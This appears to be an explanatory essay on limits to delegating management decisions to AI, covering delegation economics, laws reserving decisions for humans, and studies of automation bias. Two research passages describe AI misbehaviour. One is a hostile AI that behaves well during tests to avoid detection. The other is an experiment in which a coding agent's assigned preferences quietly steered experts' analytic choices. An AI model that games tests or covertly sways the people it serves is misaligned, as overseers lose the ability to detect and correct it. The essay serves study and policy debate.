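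Competition creates another problem, because the people who judge whether AI is ready often gain from saying yes. Suppose the firm pays only $1,000 of each $10,000 loss and its customers bear the rest. A human decision now costs the firm $100, so it gains by delegating to any AI with an error rate below 10%. Counting everyone's losses, the limit should still be 5.5%. An AI that errs 9% of the time saves the firm $10 per decision and costs its customers an extra $360. Any rival that adopts it can cut prices, which pushes more careful firms to follow. Competition among AI developers puts similar pressure on those who decide whether a model is safe to release.

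Designers of adjustable limits recognise that organisations may loosen them. In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI, Bara (2026) warns that organisations under pressure to produce more will "ratchet delegation upward". In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) admit that a firm could adjust the thresholds in their procedure until the procedure approved whatever saved money.

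Distrust of the judge is a strong reason for a ban when good AI is about as accurate as people, but a weak one when it is much more accurate. If everyone's losses count and the $10,000 figure still applies, approving an AI that errs 5.2% of the time saves $30 per decision, while approving one that errs 9% of the time costs $350. If these are the only two kinds of system, a ban is better when more than about 8% of approvals go to the worse kind. If the good systems instead err only 1% of the time, each correct approval saves $450 per decision, and a ban is better only when more than 56% of approvals are mistaken.

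As with the health insurer that gains from rejecting valid claims, outside audits or a law making the firm pay the full $10,000 might correct a biased judge. A ban is most useful where neither would work.

Some mistakes are expensive to undo. Suppose a bank could save $500,000 a year by letting AI make all its loan decisions, but there is a one-in-five chance that AI would do worse than the underwriters. By the time the bank found out, the underwriters would have left, and rebuilding the team would cost $5 million. The expected cost of rebuilding is therefore $1 million, which is more than the $500,000 in savings the bank would forgo by running a year's trial first, so it should run the trial if that would settle the question. If the underwriters could return within a week, the bank might as well hand the decisions to AI at once.

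Irreversibility is thus a reason to keep the option of reversing course, and to wait until the evidence arrives. It supports a permanent rule only if no trial could reveal the danger in time, as with a one-in-a-million mistake that would bankrupt the firm. Even then, reserving the decision for managers reduces the danger only if they are less likely than AI to make that mistake.

AI can also repeat one error across thousands of decisions. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions with an error rate of 5% and a loss of $10,000 per error. If many underwriters make their mistakes independently, there will nearly always be between 450 and 550 errors, costing about $5 million. If a single AI instead has a 5% chance of misjudging all the applicants and otherwise gets them all right, the average loss is still $5 million, but there is a 5% chance of losing $100 million. The inequality treats the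 two cases as equal, though only the second could cause a bank with $50 million in capital to fail.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Human underwriters can also make the same mistakes at the same time, as many did before the 2008 financial crisis, and a flaw in one program is easier to correct than a habit shared by a hundred people. The risk is a good reason to limit how many decisions one system makes before somebody checks the results, or to divide the decisions between two different systems, but not to bar AI from making them altogether.

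### A ceiling instead of a ban

Firms can also limit *how* AI decides. Economists have studied such limits for human employees since the 1970s. In the standard model, one party delegates a decision to another that knows more about it but has somewhat different aims. The first party can restrict the second's choices but can't use payments to influence them. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with introducing the problem in 1977 and solving its simplest case.

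Suppose the right price for a product lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An AI can identify the right price, but the firm knows only the range. The AI's target is *b* above the right price, where *b* is less than one half. The firm's loss is the square of the gap between the price charged and the right price, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

Holmström's solution is to let AI choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. If the ceiling is *k*, AI charges *k* whenever the right price is above *k* − *b*. In those cases the right price is between *k* − *b* and 1, and averages (*k* − *b* + 1)/2. The firm should set the ceiling equal to that average, because otherwise the price would be too high or too low on average whenever the ceiling applied. Solving *k* = (*k* − *b* + 1)/2 gives *k* = 1 − *b*.

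If *b* is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8 and affects the price only when the right price is above 0.6. The firm's average loss is then about 0.029, compared with 0.040 if it let AI choose freely and 0.083 if it banned AI from setting prices and always charged 0.5.

For example, the right price for a custom-built pump might be anywhere between $400 and $500. The AI adds $20 because the firm told it to maximise this quarter's margin and didn't mention later orders. The best price ceiling is $480, which gives a typical pricing error (the square root of the average squared error) of about $17. The error would be $20 with no ceiling and $29 if the firm charged everyone $450.

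The ban does so badly partly because the model assumes that only AI can tell one order from another. A sales manager who knows the customers would do much better than a flat $450, so the ban would cost less. Still, in the model, no discretion is best only when the conflict of aims, *b*, reaches one half, meaning that AI's preferred price is too high by half the entire range of possible prices. The ceiling is then 0.5, the price the firm would have charged anyway.

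The best ceiling also changes with the AI's bias. If the firm rewrites its instructions and the bias falls from $20 to $5, the ceiling should rise from $480 to $495. The online retailer Zalando's price guardrails are a practical example of bounded delegation.

However, a simple ceiling is not always the best limit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample, adapted here to pump prices. Suppose the right price is either $440 or $490, with equal chances, and AI would charge $10 more than the right price. If the firm allows only those two prices, AI picks the one nearest to the $450 or $500 it would otherwise charge, which is the right price each time. No ceiling does as well. Jia also proves that if the firm knows only the average of the right prices and wants to protect itself against the worst case, choosing the ceiling at random beats any single ceiling, though a firm might find a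 random ceiling hard to explain to its customers.

It may also be unclear how biased the AI is. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that if losses grow fast enough as errors get larger, it is best to set the same ceiling for every agent, whatever its bias. A firm that buys AI systems from several suppliers could then use one limit for all the systems.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers the worse possibility that the AI wants to harm the firm. Its approach is to limit the damage a hostile system can do by restricting the AI's information as well as its discretion. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which the firm relies on testing. If the AI can't remember previous tests and the firm runs enough of them, a hostile system eventually either reveals its hostility or behaves well to avoid detection. Limits on discretion are more useful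 when a firm can't test that thoroughly.

### Formal and real authority

Ceilings and bans both depend on the firm's controls working as written. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone with the right to decide but little information tends to accept what a better-informed subordinate proposes. Giving the subordinate more real authority encourages initiative, but the person in charge loses control.

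*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI that supports managers' decisions. A system that chooses which options to show and how to describe their trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the final sign-off. If the pump firm's AI offers its manager $450, $455 and $460, she may never consider $480, even though she could type it in.

Her own incentives have the same effect. Suppose that checking a quote properly takes $20 of her time and catching a bad one saves $300. If one quote in ten is bad, a check saves $30 on average and is worth doing. If the AI improves until only one in fifty is bad, a check saves $6 on average, and a sensible manager stops checking. The firm's rule against delegation formally remains in force because she still signs every quote, but the AI now makes the decisions.

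As AI improves, a human approver has less reason to check its work. This is a problem for fixed prohibitions, because human approval is the usual way to enforce them. Workload makes the problem worse, since a manager who approves the work of fifty AI agents will have less real authority over each than one who approves the work of two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the idea of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise, and notes that the right number depends on how much the firm values reliability compared with cost.

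Managers may also stop learning what they need to know to disagree. Ball and Gao point out that someone with little control over a decision gains little from learning more about it. A sales manager whose figures rarely change the quote has less reason to visit customers. For managers to keep making the decision in practice, the firm would have to give them their own sources of information and the time to use them, which raises the human cost *c* and makes the prohibition more expensive.

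### Proposals for limits that move

Several papers from 2026 propose procedures for adjusting AI's authority as evidence comes in. None of them reports results from a working firm.

Bara's HAIF sorts work into four tiers, from AI assisting a person to AI working alone within set bounds. The team rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how bad an error would be and how well AI has done on that kind of task so far. To move up through the tiers, AI must complete at least three, then five, then eight work cycles without a critical error, which takes at least 32 weeks if each cycle lasts two weeks. After a critical error it is demoted immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion. Delegation is therefore harder to extend than to withdraw, which is a sensible answer to competitive pressure.

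HAIF is less flexible than it first appears. When an error would have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, even a proven AI on a well-defined, easily checked task stays in the second tier, where a person reviews everything before it goes out. This is a fixed prohibition on delegating high-stakes decisions, which the inequality doesn't support. Bara also requires a named human owner for all AI output, without exception. He demonstrates the framework on an invented six-person software team and describes its numbers as estimates that still need testing.

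Rodríguez Arias and colleagues at the Santander bank's AI Lab present a protocol for deciding whether to automate a whole role. It first requires an expected net benefit of at least 15%, then scores four risks from 0 to 1: losing unwritten knowledge, losing the ability to cope when AI fails, future regulation and loss of trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. In the paper's examples, AI takes over entering invoices, but people keep reviewing software architecture because the risk of losing unwritten knowledge scores 0.80.

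This is the only one of the three that explicitly scores irreversible losses and shared failures. But the weights and thresholds come from discussions within the lab, the roles are stylised, and a study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions has no results yet. The scored inputs also omit the AI's error rate, so a firm could halve its AI's errors and get the same answer. This makes the protocol as it stands a poor guide to how limits should change as AI improves.

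Dixon's *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to providing a test. His system combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method the firm already trusts, and changes the weight on each as evidence about the AI accumulates. For example, if the AI recommends putting 80% of a portfolio in shares, the trusted method recommends 40%, and the AI has a weight of one quarter, the firm puts in 50%. The AI's weight falls when the evidence is uncertain or unstable, or when the likely consequences are bad. Its stated confidence has no direct effect on the weight.

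Dixon ran 500 simulations of investment markets for each of four kinds of AI. Always using the established method is equivalent to a ban on AI, so his results allow a rough comparison of a ban, full delegation and a moving limit. The table shows average annual growth.

| Quality of the AI | Established method only | AI only | Moving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
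| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Excellent | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The moving weight works like insurance. Across the four kinds of AI, it is never the worst choice and is the best for only one, where its lead over the ban is small enough to be due to chance. If all four kinds were equally likely, it would earn 4.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for the ban and 3.4% for full delegation. A firm that already knew its AI was excellent would do worse by using the moving weight.

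Dixon also compared his system with five simpler ways of adjusting the weight. It came first for three of four kinds of AI and second when the AI was persistently poor. But the comparison favoured his system, because he scored them all on a measure that it is designed to optimise, one that penalises risky delegation.

The system did less well when Dixon replayed historical market data with stored AI recommendations. With the most reliable AI, it achieved a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 0.39, while following the AI alone would have achieved 1.56. In another replay, Dixon gradually improved the AI's evidence. The weight on AI rose from 26% to 76%, as he intended, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero.

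The approach also suits investment better than most management decisions, because a firm can move a portfolio part of the way towards the AI's advice but can't partly dismiss a worker or partly approve a merger. For such decisions, the weight given to the AI's advice would have to become the share of cases that AI decides, and somebody would have to choose which employees' cases go to the AI.

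## Decisions that the law already reserves for people

Where legislators restrict automated decisions about people, they mostly name a kind of decision and require a person to make, approve or review it, whatever the AI's error rate. They have not adopted anything like Dixon's moving weight for such decisions. These laws cover votes on company boards, dismissals, loan refusals and denials of medical treatment. Depending on its wording, a rule can require anything from a person's name on a register to a doctor's reading of a patient's file.

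### Seats on boards

Company law has the plainest prohibitions. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. Germany requires the same for both the management board that runs a public company and the supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. The UK's Companies Act 2006 is less strict. It requires "at least one director who is a natural person", so one company can sit on another's board beside a human. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015, but ten years later no government had brought it into force.

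An AI system can't become a director through the gap in the UK rule, because British law doesn't treat it as a person of any kind. But a company that holds a directorship might use AI to decide how to vote.

A human satisfies these rules just by holding a board seat. Compliance is therefore easy to check, but it is weak evidence of who really decides, since a director could ask AI how to vote on every item and always follow its advice. Other duties limit such reliance on AI. UK directors must "exercise independent judgment", and members of a German supervisory board may not have others do their work for them. In Delaware, the board itself must approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it.

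Courts have sometimes examined how a board reached its decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study. The next year, Delaware's legislature let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness.

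Boards can delegate most other decisions. Delaware requires only that a company's business be run "by or under the direction of" its board, so the pump firm's directors can let managers set prices, and the managers can delegate that task to AI. The directors must still oversee the result. Many boards are now setting further limits of their own. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives in which 49% of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions humans should keep. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI software to boards.

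Germany's natural-person rule dates from 1965, so its drafters did not have modern AI in mind. The usual reason for such rules is that courts need someone they can fine, disqualify or imprison, and a shell company is a poor substitute. Better AI would not remove this concern about accountability. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, applies the same reasoning to AI directors in Birchall's article, saying that "A bot cannot be held personally responsible in law".

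In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with a vote. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's chief executive says it "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, yet SKAI remains on the board as a pilot, according to a filing that Birchall cites.

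The breach may have had so little effect partly because few people can challenge the board's decisions. Mondaq's *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors* explains that a board member can challenge an unlawful decision in court only if they missed the meeting or voted against it. A shareholder can do so if the decision harms the shareholder or the company, but the fund's only shareholder is the one that appointed SKAI.

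SKAI's vote will also rarely change a decision. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI alongside seven people, so if everyone votes and a simple majority decides, SKAI can change the result only when the people split four to three. The pilot may not last in its present form. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that Kazakhstan is again moving to overhaul the fund after a corruption scandal.

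### Dismissal and discipline

The European Union's Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". A platform therefore can't comply by letting AI suspend a courier and offering a human review afterwards.

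Platforms must also give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and must not punish them for doing so. A worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. But the directive doesn't specify what the human must read before deciding, so a manager could click "confirm" on a list of 200 suspensions and claim to have decided each one.

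The directive mostly binds companies through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) reported slow progress in August and expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend it beyond platform work. Until a country passes its law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

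California took two attempts to pass a rule for employers. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act". In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reprints, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill restricted too many uses of AI, such as relying mainly on customer ratings to reward good employees. He did not object to having humans decide dismissals, and he shared the bill author's concern that unregulated systems could harm workers.

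Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the result, and can't use the result if the human finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on a system and that a human checked the output. The act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so employers could argue that a manager's brief involvement means neither term applies.

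Lawmakers weakened the human reviewer's role before they passed the bill. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final version lets the reviewer rely on the same data that the system used. If an employer's AI proposed dismissing the warehouse worker who missed six shifts because her father was dying, a reviewer could count six absences in the attendance record and corroborate the dismissal without speaking to her.

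They also narrowed who could use the law. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they replaced "worker" with "employee", removed "deactivation" (being cut off from an app) and dropped a worker's right to bring a lawsuit. Limiting the law to employees leaves out independent contractors, including many of the drivers and couriers whom the EU directive was written to protect. The section on proof still mentions deactivation once, apparently by oversight.

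Under the California law, once someone shows that a system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. An employer that saves $100 by skipping a review gains on average if its chance of paying the penalty is below 20%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, so the deterrent is probably stronger than that. A union can also waive the whole law in a collective agreement that protects its members from algorithmic management in some other way, so California allows workers to bargain over whether a human must decide.

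### Credit and other decisions with serious effects

The most general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

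Guidance from European data protection authorities requires human involvement to go beyond a routine signature. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. In one case, a bank refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it had weighted her details, and argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. But the bank couldn't explain the score, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

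In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. A bank employee might have had the formal right to approve the loan, but in the economists' terms the score had the real authority. The ruling makes Article 22 harder to avoid than a rule that depends on who signs the letter, but also harder to apply, because the same score may count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another that often departs from it.

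The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets firms automate most decisions that seriously affect people. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what that phrase covers.

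Under the change, a British employer could let AI dismiss the warehouse worker and have a person hear her case afterwards, as long as the decision used no sensitive data. She would still have whatever protection ordinary employment law gives her against unfair dismissal.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital laws. Its version would set out when automated decisions are allowed and clarify that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later compromise draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, appeared to remove the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

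The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the original Article 22 still applies as of December 2026.

### Health insurance

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

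This rule is more specific than the employment and privacy rules because it sets out who must decide and what they must look at. It also applies only to refusals, so an insurer can let AI approve a knee operation within a minute but needs a clinician to refuse one. This makes sense because the insurer's incentives favour wrongful refusals. The pump firm could adopt a similar rule by letting AI grant refunds but not refuse them.

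The requirement to consider the patient's record addresses a known problem. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a simple matching program to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report is right, a licensed doctor formally made every decision, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. SB 1120 would forbid such quick reviews of medical necessity, but enforcing it would require finding out how long the doctors took. The law also doesn't cover many patients, because states can't regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves.

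### What the rules rest on, and whether they move

None of these laws lapses when AI reaches a given error rate. But people gave different reasons for them, and some of those reasons would weaken as AI improves.

The board rules would still be needed if AI were perfect, because their purpose is to have someone who can answer for the company. Article 22 is also partly about accountability. In 1978 France had barred courts from basing judgements of people's behaviour on automated profiles. In 1992 the European Commission, defending the rule that later became Article 22, warned that people might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and so abandon their own responsibility. That risk may well grow as the results get better. The right to contest a decision also has a purpose that depends on how well AI performs, which is to help people correct mistakes.

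The case for California's employment law, SB 947, relied more heavily on AI's failures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and quoted two Princeton researchers who wrote that predictive AI "often does not work at all". Neither point would support the law if the systems worked. The bill's author also argued on principle that AI must remain a tool under human control. The law has no expiry date or accuracy threshold, so it will stay in force even if the systems become reliable.

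Some of California's other new laws seem to protect jobs as much as decisions. In 2026 the state required public school employees and contractors to be human and barred its state university from replacing faculty with AI, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that lawyers may no longer hand core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. People can want to keep teachers employed regardless of how well AI teaches or who answers for a pupil's results. Unions sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Political strength therefore probably explains some of the timing.

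AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In that time the UK loosened its rule and the European Commission tried to, while California added new ones. The British government and the Commission argued mainly that simpler rules would reduce costs and help innovation. Lawmakers on both sides made little use of error rates, such as how often AI and human managers dismiss the wrong person. One would expect them to cite such figures if the limits were based on measured performance. The laws are therefore useful examples of how to write a prohibition, but poor evidence of which decisions AI makes badly.

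### The case that the rules are too rigid

A prohibition can do harm when AI makes better decisions than the people who must decide instead. Suppose a delivery platform suspends 10,000 accounts a year for suspected fraud, and 3% of its staff's suspensions are mistaken compared with 1% of its AI's. The directive protects couriers as a group, but under these assumptions, having staff decide would cause 300 couriers a year to lose work wrongly instead of 100. Nobody has established such figures for platforms in general, and the directive gives platforms little reason to collect them.

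Reserved decisions can also be urgent. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her, the platform may want to suspend him at once. Article 10 has no exception for emergencies, so somebody must be on duty to do it, which a large platform can afford more easily than a small one. The problem is more with the drafting than with the idea of reserving decisions for people. Lawmakers could solve it by letting AI impose a suspension that expires after a few hours unless a person confirms it.

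A coalition of business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce made a broader complaint, telling the California committee that SB 947 covered even low-risk systems and would discourage firms from developing tools that could reduce bias in human decisions. State senator Steven Choi had asked Newsom to veto SB 7 partly because it also applied where people were already involved in the decision (Choi (2025), in *Veto Request*). The final SB 947 addresses some of this criticism, since its main duties apply to discipline and dismissal and largely exclude scheduling and task assignment.

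### The case that the rules are too easy to satisfy

A company can obey many of these rules without letting a person change the outcome. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, warns that the person supposedly "in the loop" often has limited time, information and practical authority. A company may call a system's output a recommendation while its staff treat it as the default decision. The review then becomes, in DLA Piper's words, "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard".

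Rules that apply only to "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because adding any human step may be enough to avoid them. The SCHUFA judgment and the UK's word "meaningful" both address this gap, but applying them requires a court or regulator to investigate how a firm works in practice. A worker who has just lost her job can't tell how long the manager who signed the letter spent on her file.

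Lawmakers can define the human's role more strictly. Spain's data protection agency emphasised in 2024 that any assessment of human intervention must consider the overseers' qualifications and diligence, according to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*. The EU's AI Act is stricter about some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Under the text reproduced by DATUREX, nobody may act on a match until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers allowed exceptions for police and border control, and a 2026 regulation postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

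Two reviewers cost more than one, and both may accept whatever the AI proposes. A regulator could require firms to report how often reviewers reject the AI's proposals, but a rejection rate of 1% might mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. To tell which, someone would have to slip known mistakes into the proposals and count how many the reviewers catch.

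## Experiments on whether a required human approval is a real decision

A rule that reserves a decision for people usually requires a person to approve it. Researchers can test whether that person really decides by leaving them the final say, varying what the AI recommends and measuring how much their choices change. If the choices nearly always follow the recommendation, the approver has formal authority but little real authority, and the rule protects much less than it appears to.

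### A trial with professional analysts

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the most direct test so far. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference (statistical methods for working out what causes what) to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommend a policy. All 50 had passed a test of their statistical knowledge, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). But almost a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

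The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise close it. To estimate the effect, each analyst had to make four choices, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and whether to give large farms more weight. Both options were defensible in each case, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the board's decision.

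For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Among analysts who had already taken a side and whose agent disagreed, 60% switched. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

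Most analysts' accounts did not reveal this influence. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. So a firm can't find out who is deciding by asking its managers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, draws the same conclusion about people's disclosures of how much they relied on AI.

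The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference there moved the result by 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agents' assigned preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Human approval of the final decision may therefore come too late. If the pump firm's AI has already chosen to value a customer by one year's orders instead of five, a manager who approves $455 has accepted that choice too, perhaps without noticing.

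Neither option was wrong, so the 86% figure doesn't measure errors. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a reasonable suggestion, and in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The trial used a single task with invented data, in a field the analysts didn't know. A sales manager who has dealt with a customer for ten years might be harder to sway. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

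The assigned preferences were artificial, but agents also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many firms use the same model, their managers could all favor the same options while believing they had decided independently.

Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws, compared with 6% of those who used AI, and they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 with AI. The group is small, and better analysts may have been more likely to choose AI, but the comparison suggests that a firm that banned AI to protect its analysts' independence could end up with worse analysis.

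### Automation bias

Psychologists studied deference to machines long before AI agents existed. They call it automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. An approver with this bias can make an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as signing a $45 quote that should have been $450, or an error of omission by missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as a customer's impending bankruptcy.

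*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and checked their other instruments less when the automation was present. It also describes dermatologists becoming less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI. Researchers can distinguish such deference from ordinary ignorance by recording people's judgements first, then counting how many correct ones they abandon after seeing wrong advice.

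*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training alone does not prevent it. It also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. The Transmitter reports that among 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used it.

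The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. The sales manager who stops checking quotes because checks cost more than they save behaves in much the same way. A firm adds to the problem if it lets her approve a quote with one click but makes her fill in a form to reject it.

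People don't always defer, however. In an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors, an AI diagnosis changed their estimates of a patient's risk less than an equally informative rapid test did (DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026)). Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a tool that estimated defendants' risk, but gradually returned to their old habits. Approvers like these make real decisions, but they may also ignore good advice.

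Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, applied this evidence to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that by promising oversight, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the staff who operate them when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

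Green was writing about governments, but a company could apply the same burden of proof to its own approval rules. His first objection depends on how well people perform, so better training or a better-designed approval step could weaken it. His second would still hold if the oversight reassured people about a system the firm should never have bought.

### Whether a human final say improves decisions

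Deference is harmful only if people would otherwise have done better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Martech Zone gives the difference as 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the usual spread in scores.

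The combinations did usually beat people working without AI. How well they did depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI's help 69%. Giving people the final say therefore led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred than using AI alone. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. People who are better at a task seem better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

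If this pattern holds for management decisions, human approval improves decisions while managers are better than AI and makes them worse once AI overtakes them. For anyone concerned with performance, that favours a limit that changes as AI improves. But all these experiments predate current models, and identifying birds is very different from deciding whether to close a factory. They also measured accuracy, so they can't show whether an employee is owed a human decision.

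More recently, Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* described research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. But the doctors and models made their diagnoses separately, whereas an approver usually sees the AI's answer first and may repeat its mistakes.

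The pump firm could get some of that benefit by having its manager write down a price before she sees the AI's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Setting a price first also takes most of the time AI was supposed to save, so the firm might do it only for large orders.

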